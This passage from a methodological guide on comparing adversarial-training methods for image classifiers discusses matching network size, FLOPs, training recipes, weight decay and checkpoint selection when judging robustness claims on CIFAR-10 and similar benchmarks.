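Most of these changes are as large as the whole gain from WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20. The same paper reports two figures for WRN-34-20, 52.91% with plain PGD-AT and 56.82% with the final recipe. LTD's WRN-34-10 would beat the plain PGD-AT network by 4.03 points, but this large lower bound mostly reflects a weaker baseline. The narrow win over the final recipe is better evidence that LTD is a strong setup.

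Settings tuned on a small network can also hurt a large baseline. With extra data, a learning-rate schedule with sudden drops beat cosine on WRN-28-10, 58.41% to 57.87%, but Gowal and colleagues found cosine better on larger networks. The best weight for the TRADES penalty also rises with width. A group that tunes its recipe on a small network and then trains the large baseline once may therefore underestimate the effect of size or even find a negative one.

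Old baselines can cause the same problem even when the networks are the same size. Jia and colleagues compare a version of LAS-AT with a PGD-AT figure from 2017, 45.8% under PGD-20, which they copied from the FAT paper and list under WRN-34-10. Their method leads by 9.8 points. In another of their tables, the PGD-AT baseline uses early stopping, and LAS-AT leads by only 1.4 points (56.49% against 55.08%). Their AWP baseline is also low, at 53.90% under AutoAttack on WRN-34-10, compared with 56.17% on RobustBench. Adding LAS to AWP gains 1.62 points in the paper but only 0.09 on the leaderboard. Jia and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a gain that varies this much is poor evidence that LAS improves on AWP.

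Overfitting could also make a larger network less robust. A larger network can fit the training images more closely, so if a paper reports the last checkpoint, a large baseline may have lost more robust accuracy by then than a small one would have. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks were more robust despite overfitting, so overfitting is less likely to reverse the benefit of size. Even so, a new method's win is suspect if its figure comes from its best checkpoint and the large baseline's comes from its last. Weight averaging reduces this risk, since Gowal and colleagues found that it kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs.

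The method effect can also change with network size. In two pairs of methods on RobustBench, the method that ranks higher on the smaller network ranks lower on the larger one. The methods in the first pair use no extra data, and those in the second both use a million synthetic images.

| Methods compared | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Adversarial Training* minus *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy* | −1.42 (ResNet-18) | +0.23 (WRN-34-10) |
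| *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable* minus *Fixing Data Augmentation* | +0.31 (WRN-28-10) | −0.85 (WRN-70-16) |

Differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points between single networks could be due to chance, so the reversals are uncertain. The larger changes, 1.65 points in the first pair and 1.16 in the second, are less likely to be chance, though the training recipes in these papers may also have changed between sizes.

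Because of such changes, the same gap can be correctly split into method and size effects in two ways. The augmentation method on ResNet-18 scores 5.56 points below *Scaling Adversarial Training* on WRN-34-10. Adding the missing ResNet-18 result for *Scaling Adversarial Training* gives a method effect of +1.42 and a size effect of 6.98. Adding the missing WRN-34-10 result for the augmentation method gives a method effect of −0.23 and a size effect of 5.33. The augmentation method is better on the small network and slightly worse on the large one, so which method is better depends on the network.

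The lower bound mostly holds despite this problem. If a new method on a small network beats a baseline on a large one, and neither method gets worse with size, the new method must beat the baseline by at least the published gap on either network. But the bound doesn't extend to a still larger network, where the order could reverse.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Researchers use tables like these to claim that their method is better, that it achieves the same robustness with less computation, or that it has the best score so far. An unequal comparison can be enough to support one of these claims but give no evidence for another.

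Showing that a method itself is better requires testing both methods on the same network with the same training recipe and data, preferably at two network sizes, because the ranking can change with size. A clear win over a larger, well-tuned baseline is an acceptable substitute. LTD's 0.73-point gain over AWP is the right type of evidence, but its first place in a table of mixed network sizes is not.

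When the claim is equal robustness with fewer resources, the networks are meant to differ. The evidence has to show that clean and robust accuracy are both about equal and that the new method uses fewer resources. LTD on WRN-34-10 does well on the first requirement. Its robust accuracy matches that of the WRN-34-20 from *Uncovering the Limits*, and its clean accuracy is only 0.43 points lower (85.21% against 85.64%), with a quarter of the parameters.

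The comparison also needs the baseline's result on the small network. Without it, the method may get credit for a reduction in network size that the baseline could also have achieved. AWP alone had already reached 56.17% on WRN-34-10, within 0.7 points of the larger network's result, so most of LTD's reduction in size was possible without soft labels.

Using a smaller network doesn't necessarily reduce training time, because some methods need a second network. LTD needs a teacher network, though ordinary training is quick compared with adversarial training. LAS-AT also trains the network that selects its attacks, which raised the training time on ResNet-18 from 261 minutes for PGD-AT to 365. If LAS-AT matched a baseline using a network that takes 20% less time to train, it would save no training time overall, although the smaller network would still take less compute to run afterwards.

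A claim to the best score so far needs no matched network at all. It needs the same threat model, the same rules on extra data, an equally strong attack and an up-to-date list of competitors. The mistake is to treat the improvement over the previous best score as the method effect. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by reporting both:

| | Gain over the previous best | Gain at equal size | Remainder |
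|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra data | 3.46 | 3.12 | 0.34 |
| With extra data | 6.35 | 3.27 | 3.08 |

The remainder is what their recipe gained from moving to WRN-70-16, starting from WRN-34-20 without extra data and from WRN-28-10 with it. Nearly half of the 6.35-point improvement on the record came from the larger network. Even the 3.27 points gained at equal size come from several changes to the recipe, and probably from a better choice of extra images. On WRN-70-16, using their own selection of images instead of Carmon and colleagues' raised robust accuracy from 65.06% to 65.87%.

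## Decide what to hold equal

"The same size" can refer to parameters, operations per image, training compute or memory. Two networks can match on one of these and differ twofold on another, so the choice of which to hold equal can change the result of a comparison.

If the new method changes only the training, both methods should use the same network, which makes parameters, FLOPs and memory equal at test time. Training compute may still differ, because methods use different numbers of attack steps.

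### What adversarial training costs

A simple formula is enough for most comparisons:

$$C = E \times n \times (K+1) \times c,$$

where $E$ is the number of epochs, $n$ the number of images per epoch, $K$ the number of attack steps, and $c$ the cost of one forward and one backward pass for one image.

The formula overstates the cost of the attack. An attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights, so its backward pass costs about as much as a forward pass. Updating the weights needs a backward pass that costs about twice as much. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the passes for TRADES with ten attack steps this way:

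- 20 forward passes' worth of computation for the ten steps;
- 1 for the clean predictions that the attack needs;
- 2 for the loss on the clean and attacked images;
- 4 for the backward pass through both.

The total is 27, or nine times the amount for ordinary training, which needs about three. By the same count, PGD-AT needs 23, or 7.7 times as much as ordinary training, while the formula gives 11 times. This saving depends on the code, because some programs compute the weight gradients at every attack step and then discard them.

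When both networks train with the same method, the correction cancels out. It matters more when the methods use different numbers of attack steps. Going from one step to ten multiplies PGD-AT's compute by 5.5 according to the formula, but by 4.6 according to the finer count. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that TRADES needs 30% more compute than PGD-AT on WRN-28-10 with one step and 8% more with ten.

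### Equal parameters

Parameter count is easy to measure, doesn't depend on the hardware and determines how much storage a network needs. However, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, consider it the most problematic of the common efficiency measures. One of their examples is the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and applies the same weights to each. Widening the patches from 8 to 64 pixels raises their ViT-B's parameter count from 86.5 million to 95.3 million but cuts the operations per image from 78.5 billion to 0.93 billion.

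Wide residual networks of the usual shape mostly avoid this problem. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the cost of training them with ten-step TRADES follows

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of images processed in training, counting repeats. The error was never more than 1% in their runs. Dividing by 27 passes, and by two to count a multiplication and its addition as one operation, gives about 145 operations per parameter for each image. Matching the parameters of two such networks therefore also matches their FLOPs.

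The two can diverge for networks of other shapes. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang and colleagues trained more than 1,200 networks. (This is not the Huang who studied 125 variants of WRN-34-10.) The table below shows some of their results with TRADES and no extra data, averaged over three runs. RobustResNet is their design, and WRN-34-R is the earlier design with a smaller last stage.

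| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 5.20 | 51.66% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 9.60 | 51.97% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 18.6 | 52.63% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 38.8 | 52.80% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 | 19.1 | 53.23% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 5.11 | 54.42% |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 39.0 | 10.8 | 55.49% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 | 39.4 | 56.29% |

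WRN-34-12 and WRN-34-R have nearly the same number of parameters, but WRN-34-R takes about twice as much computation to train. Training either network for 100 epochs on 50,000 images with ten attack steps takes 55 million pairs of forward and backward passes, counting one pair per image for each attack step and one for the weight update. If a backward pass takes twice as many operations as a forward pass, one pair takes 28.8 billion operations on WRN-34-12 and 57.3 billion on WRN-34-R. The totals are $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ and $3.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations.

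Matching networks by FLOPs instead of parameters also cuts WRN-34-R's accuracy lead roughly in half. WRN-34-R is 1.26 points ahead of WRN-34-12, which has about the same number of parameters, but only 0.60 points ahead of WRN-46-14, which needs about the same number of FLOPs.

A fixed parameter budget is still useful for finding where extra parameters help. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained over 150 networks on ImageNet, most with about 26 million parameters, as in ResNet-50. To test single design choices, they used a fast form of adversarial training with a one-step attack and 15 epochs. They measured robust accuracy under ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

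Larger filters looked very good when the number of parameters was not held fixed. Replacing ResNet-50's 3 by 3 filters with 7 by 7 ones raised robust accuracy from 30.43% to 34.67%, but it also tripled the parameters. Peng and colleagues later enlarged their own 26-million-parameter design to about 46 million parameters in three ways. Larger filters gave the lowest robust accuracy at that size, 41.00%, compared with 41.43% for extra width and 42.06% for extra depth.

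The final small design, RobArch-S, reached 44.14% accuracy under AutoAttack after full adversarial training, compared with 34.96% for ResNet-50. The larger WideResNet50-2, with 69 million parameters, reached 38.14%. On these figures, changing the design at a fixed parameter count added 9.18 percentage points, while moving to the larger standard network added 3.18.

But networks with matched parameter counts still differed in computation. One of the first improvements changed the number of blocks in ResNet-50's four stages from 3, 4, 6 and 3 to 5, 8, 13 and 1. This replaces two blocks in the last stage, which have many parameters, with thirteen blocks in earlier stages, with fewer parameters each. The parameter count barely changes, but an ordinary ResNet-50 block needs about 218 million operations in any stage, so eleven more blocks add roughly 60% to the computation. The change raised robust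 accuracy by 2.90 points, but with only parameters matched, we can't tell how much of that a standard network with 60% more computation would have gained.

### Equal FLOPs per image

FLOPs are the better quantity to hold equal when the question is how much robustness a method can achieve with a given amount of computation. They also determine most of the compute needed for training, provided both methods use the same number of epochs and attack steps.

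Equal FLOPs don't make two architectures equivalent, though. Huang and colleagues varied the number of blocks per stage in 343 networks and the width of each stage in 512 others. Total depth had a rank correlation of 0.56 with robust accuracy, and total width only 0.22. The correlation would be 1 if deeper or wider networks always did better. Networks with similar FLOPs also differed substantially in robustness, depending on how their blocks and channels were distributed across stages.

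They then fixed the FLOPs and traded depth against width. For a network with $D_i$ blocks and width factor $W_i$ in stage $i$, they defined the depth share as

$$r_D = \frac{\sum_i D_i}{\sum_i D_i + \sum_i W_i}.$$

WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and width factors that add up to 30, so its depth share is 12/(12 + 30), or 0.29. The depth share of WRN-70-16 is 0.41. Huang and colleagues tested shares from 0.3 to 0.95 at 5 and 20 billion operations. Robust accuracy under a 40-step C&W attack rose until the share reached about 0.7, then fell quickly. Their recommended network for 5 billion operations has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with width factors of 5, 7 and 3. It is much deeper and narrower than WRN-28-10, which needs about the same number of operations.

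This is stronger evidence for depth than the grid of twelve networks, where the advantage at equal parameters was close to chance variation. But the same trade hurts beyond a share of 0.7, so depth is not always worth adding. Peng and colleagues also found that on ImageNet, making a network deeper and narrower eventually caused training with the one-step attack to fail.

Differences in how papers count operations can make a FLOPs match wrong. Debenedetti and colleagues give 10.5 billion FLOPs for WRN-28-10, while Huang and colleagues give 5.20 billion for the same network, because only Debenedetti and colleagues count additions as separate operations. Someone who mixed the two lists could match the 10.5 billion figure for WRN-28-10 with Huang and colleagues' 10.8 billion for RobustResNet-A2, and so give the new architecture about twice the computation.

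The other problem arises when the new design reduces computation without removing parameters, for example by shrinking the image early. Matching its FLOPs may then require an unreasonably small baseline. Dehghani and colleagues describe a language-model comparison in which the baseline had 20 million parameters and the proposed model had 425 million. The same could happen with the ImageNet version of ResNet-18, which does about a fifteenth of the computation of the CIFAR-10 version with nearly the same number of parameters. Narrowing the CIFAR-10 version to match that computation would leave it with fewer than a million parameters. In such cases, Dehghani and colleagues recommend showing more than one matched comparison.

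### Equal time or memory

Computing time matters more to researchers and users than FLOPs, which predict it imperfectly. A processor can compute the channels of a layer in parallel, but it must finish one layer before starting the next. *The Framework Tax* (2023), a study of language models, also notes that FLOPs can mispredict time because some operations run in parallel better than others. In tests by Dehghani and colleagues, a 48-layer ViT was better than a wide one with a similar number of parameters and FLOPs, but the advantage was no longer clear at equal speed.

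The deep, narrow networks that do best at equal FLOPs may do less well at equal training time. The difference may be small at moderate depth, since WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 took about equally long to train in the grid of depths and widths. But the network recommended for 5 billion operations would have a nominal depth of 74 and may need more time than WRN-28-10.

Measured time also depends on the processor, the software and how carefully the code is written. Matching methods on time is fair only if they run on the same machine with comparable implementations.

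Training time is also a problematic measure because it depends on choices that researchers can tune. If a method gets close to a baseline's accuracy in a quarter of the time, that doesn't necessarily show that it trains faster. Researchers may have tuned the baseline for the highest final accuracy, and with a shorter learning-rate schedule it might do just as well in the same time. Dehghani and colleagues consider such claims invalid unless the baseline has also had a chance to train in less time. Reaching one accuracy sooner also doesn't show which method would reach a higher accuracy first.

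Holding memory equal matters mainly when a network has to fit on a particular device. During training, the weights often take up only a small part of the memory used, because the intermediate values from every layer are also stored for the backward pass. The training recipe also affects memory use. Debenedetti and colleagues found that GELU, a smooth activation function, needed about 1.5 times the memory of ReLU. Weight averaging requires a second copy of the weights.

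### When the method adds or replaces a network

A new architecture can't use the baseline's network, so the comparison has to fix the training method and match the size. Parameters and FLOPs are both worth matching, in separate comparisons. RobustResNet-A1 beats WRN-28-10 by 2.76 points at equal FLOPs, with about half the parameters. RobustResNet-A2 has slightly more parameters than WRN-28-10 and beats it by 3.83 points, but needs twice the FLOPs. The advantage is large in both comparisons, and matching FLOPs gives the more cautious estimate.

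Architecture can matter more than size here. Even the smallest RobustResNet beats WRN-70-16 by 1.62 points with about an eighth of the operations, while going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 in the same table gains 1.14 points.

The training recipe should be the same, but a fixed recipe can suit one architecture better than another. Huang and colleagues trained the networks in the table for 100 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0002 and a TRADES weight of 6. When they compared activation functions, they first chose the best weight decay for each, because the ranking of the functions depended on it. Each architecture should get the same amount of tuning, even if it ends up with different settings. A paper that introduces both a new architecture and a new training method needs results for all four combinations of old and new, so that readers can tell which change produced the gain.

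Some methods train a second network and then discard it. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, or LBGAT, trains an ordinary classifier alongside the robust one. The robust network learns to score an attacked image much as the ordinary classifier scores the clean image. Only the robust network is used after training, so the right baseline has the same architecture as that network, and the extra training compute belongs in a separate column.

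The ordinary classifier can add very little training computation. If it is a ResNet-18 and the robust network is a WRN-34-10, the classifier needs about a twelfth of the operations per pass and no attack steps, so training it adds only about 1% to the total. But LAS-AT's second network raised training time by 40% on ResNet-18. A useful check there is to give the baseline 40% more training and keep its best checkpoint. The second network's training data must also follow the same rules, because a teacher trained on extra images can pass on what it learned from them.

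An ensemble runs all its networks at test time, so its compute is the sum of theirs. *MixedNUTS* (2024) combines the scores of an ordinary network and a robust one to improve clean accuracy while losing little robustness. The leaderboard entry that pairs a ResNet-152 with a WRN-70-16 runs both for every image, so calling it a WRN-70-16 method would leave out the ResNet-152.

The robust network alone is a necessary baseline because it shows what mixing adds. A plain average of the same two networks would show whether the particular way of mixing matters. To claim that an ensemble uses computation well, researchers also need to compare it with a single network that has the same total FLOPs. Every attack on combined networks has to target their combined output.

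### Curves of accuracy against cost

Comparing methods at a single matched budget can be misleading if one does better with small budgets and the other with large ones. Dehghani and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against all the available efficiency measures. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) gives a related reason to plot curves: experiments with a fixed amount of computation on a few model sizes support only limited conclusions, because more computation for the attack or the defence could change the outcome.

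Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, with different losses, numbers of attack steps and training lengths, and with or without a million synthetic images. They divided the range of training costs into 19 bins, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{0.01}.$$

By this fit, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by about 1.023, which would raise 55% to 56.3%. The exponent has only one significant digit, so the gain could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points, which is small either way.

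The fit also reflects one group's implementation. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published WRN-70-16 result of 63.58% and got 59.92%, despite checking their code and settings carefully. That 3.66-point difference is larger than the gain their curve predicts from ten times the computation. A curve fitted to results from one codebase therefore can't serve as the baseline for a single result from another codebase.

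Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a more detailed law to training with large synthetic datasets. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million images from several generators. For a perfect generator, one of their models of the loss is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

The first term falls as the network grows, and the second falls as the network sees more images. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. $B$ and $E$ change when the synthetic images are worse.

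For a given training budget, a larger network has to see fewer images, since cost is proportional to $ND$. Minimizing the loss under that constraint gives the best network size for the budget:

$$N^* \propto \text{FLOPs}^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

With high-quality images, the exponent is about 0.48, so with four times the compute, the best choice is a network about twice as large and about twice as many images. The optimum is fairly flat, since a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss.

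The law suggested that the previous record holder, a WRN-70-16 with 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same budget to train a WRN-82-8, which has less than a third of the parameters and so could be trained on about 3.4 times as many images. It reached 71.59%. A comparison that fixed the network size at that of the WRN-70-16 would have missed this improvement.

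Their best network, WRN-94-16, reached 73.71%, but it also received more training. By the compute formula, training it took about seven times as much computation as training WRN-82-8. The 2.12-point gap between them therefore reflects both the larger network and the extra training, although the leaderboard makes it look like an effect of size alone.

This law applies to training that uses nearly every synthetic image only once. It doesn't cover the usual setting of 50,000 images and many epochs, where a network can overfit.

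### A vision transformer against a wide residual network

Curves are most useful for comparing families of networks, because a size in one family has no exact equivalent in another. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reported 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ViT-L/2, a large ViT with patches 2 pixels wide, compared with 71.07% for the previous top entry on RobustBench, a modified WRN-70-16.

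ViT-L/2 leads the baseline by 3.90 points, but it trained for 10,000 epochs and the baseline for 2,000. After 2,000 epochs, ViT-L/2 had 72.17%, a lead of 1.10 points. The other 2.80 points came from training five times as long.

Wu and colleagues describe the two networks as comparable in parameters, but here too they differ in computation. ViT-L/2 applies about 300 million weights to each of 256 patches, which takes roughly 77 billion operations per image, while WRN-70-16 needs 38.8 billion. Including the longer training, the 74.97% result took about ten times as much computation as training a standard WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs.

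The table below shows results from both families alongside that cost. All the networks were trained with ten-step TRADES and synthetic images. The relative costs are estimates based on operations per image and training length, counting 50,000 images as one epoch.

| Network | Epochs | Operations per image (billions) | Relative training cost | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 21.9 | 0.6 | 71.31% |
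| WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 38.8 | 1.0 | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | about 6,800 | 11.5 | 1.0 | 71.59% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 21.9 | 1.7 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 77 | 2.0 | 72.17% |
| WRN-94-16 | 10,000 | 53 | 6.8 | 73.71% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 77 | 10 | 74.97% |

A straight line through WRN-82-8 and WRN-94-16, with training compute on a logarithmic scale, roughly estimates the robustness a well-chosen wide network would reach at each level of compute. The four ViT results lie between 0.2 points below this line and just over 0.8 above it. The transformers may well be better for the same training compute, but by much less than 3.90 points. If the compute needed to classify an image matters most, WRN-82-8 looks better than ViT-B/2 trained for 2,000 epochs, since it is 0.28 points more robust with about half the operations.

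Two points are too few to determine a curve, and the recipes and data also differ. Bartoldson and colleagues used a larger number of distinct synthetic images and a mixture of generators. Wu and colleagues chose their TRADES weight and label smoothing by accuracy on the test images, which may have raised their results slightly. With the usual settings for wide networks, ViT-B/2 reached 71.07% instead of 71.31%.

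Using the same recipe for both families would have been worse. When Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 with SGD, the usual optimizer for wide networks, its clean accuracy fell from 94.35% to 75.06%. They used the Lion optimizer instead and checked whether it also helped wide networks. WRN-28-10 reached 67.42% with Lion, compared with a published 67.31% with SGD, so the choice of optimizer doesn't explain the lead.

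Within the ViT family, training a smaller network for longer worked as well as training a larger one for a similar time. At the reported training speeds, 6,000 epochs of ViT-B/2 take about 7.9 hours and 2,000 epochs of ViT-L/2 take about 8.5 hours on the same hardware. ViT-B/2 was 0.35 points more robust.

### Matching the comparison to the claim

Every comparison needs the same threat model, an equally strong test attack and the same rules on extra data. What else should be equal depends on the claim.

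| Claim | Hold equal | Report as well |
|---|---|---|
| A training method improves robustness | Network and training recipe | Training cost |
| A method with a second network in training improves robustness | Network used at test time, including its recipe | Cost and data of the second network |
| An architecture is more robust | Training method and tuning effort; FLOPs in one comparison, parameters in another | Time per image |
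| An ensemble is a good use of computation | Total FLOPs per image | Each member's accuracy on its own |
| A smaller network is as robust | Clean and robust accuracy | The baseline on the smaller network |
| A method trains more cheaply | Training time on the same hardware, with both methods tuned for it | Accuracy at several budgets |
| One family of networks is better than another | Training cost at several budgets | FLOPs per image and differences in recipe |
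| A result is the best so far | Nothing further | Network, data and training cost |

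## Retrain the baseline at the matched size and test the difference

Once researchers have decided what to hold equal, they can retrain the baseline and measure the number that an unequal comparison lacks. The work goes best in this order:

1. Fix the network, the training data and the threat model. Set aside some training images that neither method will train on.
2. Train the baseline on its original network with its original recipe, and check the result against the published figure.
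3. Train the baseline on the matched network, changing nothing else.
4. Tune both methods on the matched network with the same number of trial runs, and judge the trials on the held-out images.
5. Choose the final checkpoint of each run by one rule.
6. Attack both networks with the same code and settings on all 10,000 test images, and save the outcome for each image.
7. Repeat the final runs with other random seeds and test the difference.

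Step 2 checks that the baseline's published figure can be reproduced on the original network, even though that network plays no part in the final comparison. Without this check, if the baseline scores three points lower on a smaller matched network, the cause could be the network or a bug. Two runs of the same network can differ by up to about 0.7 points by chance, so a gap that small between the rerun and the published figure is unremarkable.

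If the gap is larger and the original network was released, the first step is to attack that network. If the result matches the published figure, the problem is in the training code. Some gaps never close, as Debenedetti and colleagues found with their WRN-70-16. A method that beats such a rerun has beaten only a weaker version of the baseline.

Step 3 is sometimes free, for example when a WRN-32-10 baseline and a new method on WRN-34-10 both have five blocks per stage.

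### Why the same network is not enough

Pang and colleagues wanted to explain why PGD-AT was much more robust in one 2020 paper than in the original from 2017, even without early stopping. They reviewed the settings of 21 papers on adversarial training and found little agreement.

| Setting | Values in the 21 papers |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Training length | 30 to 300 epochs |
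| Batch size | 32 to 256 images |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 (four papers), 0.0002 (nine), 0.0005 (eight) |
| Early stopping of training | two papers |

For example, DAT and FAT share a results table in the FAT paper, but Pang and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0001 for DAT, and a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0002 for FAT.

Weight decay turned out to matter most. They trained two wide networks using PGD-AT with each of the three common values and got these robust accuracies, in percent:

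| Weight decay | WRN-34-10, PGD-10 | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | WRN-34-20, PGD-10 | WRN-34-20, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 49.45 | 46.43 | 49.74 | 47.58 |
| 0.0002 | 52.08 | 48.72 | 51.39 | 49.03 |
| 0.0005 | 56.60 | 52.19 | 57.57 | 53.26 |

On WRN-34-10, raising the weight decay from the smallest value to the largest adds 7.15 points under PGD-10 and 5.76 under AutoAttack. Doubling the width at a fixed weight decay adds between 0.3 and 1.2 points under AutoAttack. So a WRN-34-20 with a weight decay of 0.0002 is 3.16 points behind a WRN-34-10 with 0.0005. The effect of weight decay does not show up in clean accuracy, which stays within 0.3 points across all three settings on WRN-34-10.

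The TRADES code uses a weight decay of 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues use 0.0005. These two widely copied recipes also differ in how the training attack picks its random start, and in whether batch normalization uses the current batch's statistics or running averages during that attack. Pang and colleagues put the combined effect at about five points of robust accuracy. Weight decay probably accounts for most of it. The choice of statistics changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points on the six architectures they tried, though running averages raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

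The same paper's retrained TRADES networks show how a training recipe can reverse a ranking. All four networks below are WRN-34-10, and the figures are AutoAttack accuracy in percent.

| Weight decay | PGD-AT | TRADES | TRADES minus PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72 | 50.94 | +2.22 |
| 0.0005 | 52.19 | 53.83 | +1.64 |

When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES leads by about two points at either setting. If only TRADES gets the better setting, its lead grows to 5.11 points, and if only PGD-AT gets it, TRADES trails by 1.25 points. A table could report any of these four differences and still correctly list every network as WRN-34-10.

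Batch size causes a similar problem when researchers move a baseline to a larger network and must shrink the batch to fit in memory. On WRN-34-10, reducing the batch from 128 images to 64 lowered accuracy under PGD-10 by 1.91 points, or 1.74 with the learning rate halved to match. Increasing it to 512 lowered accuracy by 6.43 points at the original learning rate and by 1.11 at four times that rate. Either change in batch size could hide the benefit of doubling the width.

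Pang and colleagues used one recipe throughout, so their results also give a cleaner estimate of the size effect than leaderboard pairs do. AutoAttack accuracy was 48.51% on ResNet-18, 52.19% on WRN-34-10 and 53.26% on WRN-34-20. The 1.07-point gain from WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20 is consistent with the other estimates. The 3.68-point gain from ResNet-18 to WRN-34-10 is well below the 5.3 to 7.0 points of the two leaderboard pairs without extra data, so 3.7 is a better lower end for that range.

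They also trained a ResNet-18 using FAT's main idea, which is to stop the training attack early. Compared with PGD-AT under the same recipe, its clean accuracy was 3.2 to 4.0 points higher and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.9 to 2.6 points lower, depending on when in training the attack was allowed extra steps. Under PGD-10, its accuracy was less than one point lower. In the FAT paper, which used a copied PGD-AT result, the two methods were level under PGD-20.

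### Choosing the checkpoint

Adversarial training, unlike most ordinary training, does harm if it goes on too long. Rice and colleagues trained a wide network with PGD-AT for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on the training images kept falling. They found the same robust overfitting on other datasets, with drops of 6.6 points on SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet.

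TRADES overfits as well. Its published 56.6% depends on stopping one epoch after the learning rate drops. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code on the longer schedule, the best checkpoint reached 55.9% and the final one 49.4%. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last can therefore create a gap of six to eight points between equally good methods.

When PGD-AT was also stopped early, it reached 57.7% accuracy under the attack from the TRADES paper, 1.1 points above the published TRADES figure. However, the two networks may have differed in size. Rice and colleagues call theirs a WRN-28-10 and say that TRADES used the same architecture, but the TRADES paper gives WRN-34-10. If both labels are right, PGD-AT did better with the smaller network, and the gap at equal size is perhaps a few tenths of a point larger.

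Choosing the checkpoint that does best on the test images is a mild form of cheating, because the test images then influence the result they are supposed to measure. It is also unnecessary. Rice and colleagues chose the PreActResNet-18 checkpoint that did best on 1,000 held-out training images, and it got 53.1% on the test images. Choosing by test accuracy would have given 53.3%.

A thousand images are enough here because overfitting lowers the score by several points and every checkpoint is tested on the same images. If two settings give different outcomes on a tenth of the held-out images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about one point. That is precise enough to rule out a weight decay of 0.0001, but not to choose between two settings half a point apart. When trials are that close, it is sensible to treat them as tied and keep the simpler or more common setting.

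Other remedies don't remove the need for a checkpoint rule. Rice and colleagues tried stronger weight penalties, cutout (hiding a square of each image) and mixup (blending pairs of images), but training to the end with any of them did worse than stopping early. Smoother learning-rate schedules didn't help either, because their best checkpoints were always worse than those from schedules with sudden drops.

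### Twenty methods under one recipe

Few groups have carried out the whole procedure for more than two or three methods. The largest attempt is *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which covers fast adversarial training. This mostly replaces the ten attack steps of PGD-AT with one. Single-step methods are prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly falls to almost zero during training.

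Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase. Every method uses ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. All methods train without extra data for 100 epochs, with batches of 128, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that rises and then falls smoothly. Each method trains with three seeds, and each run keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, 1,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet.

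These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with standard deviations over the three seeds. PGD-AT appears with and without weight averaging.

| Method | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 85.35% | 48.35% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 s |
| PGD-AT, weight averaging | 82.36% | 55.05% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 55.33% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 80.68% | 56.69% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 s |
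| GAT | 85.10% | 54.91% | 49.15 ± 0.15% | 2,876 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 53.99% | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 s |
| SSAT | 84.80% | 52.40% | 38.33 ± 1.55% | 2,121 s |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 50.74% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 s |

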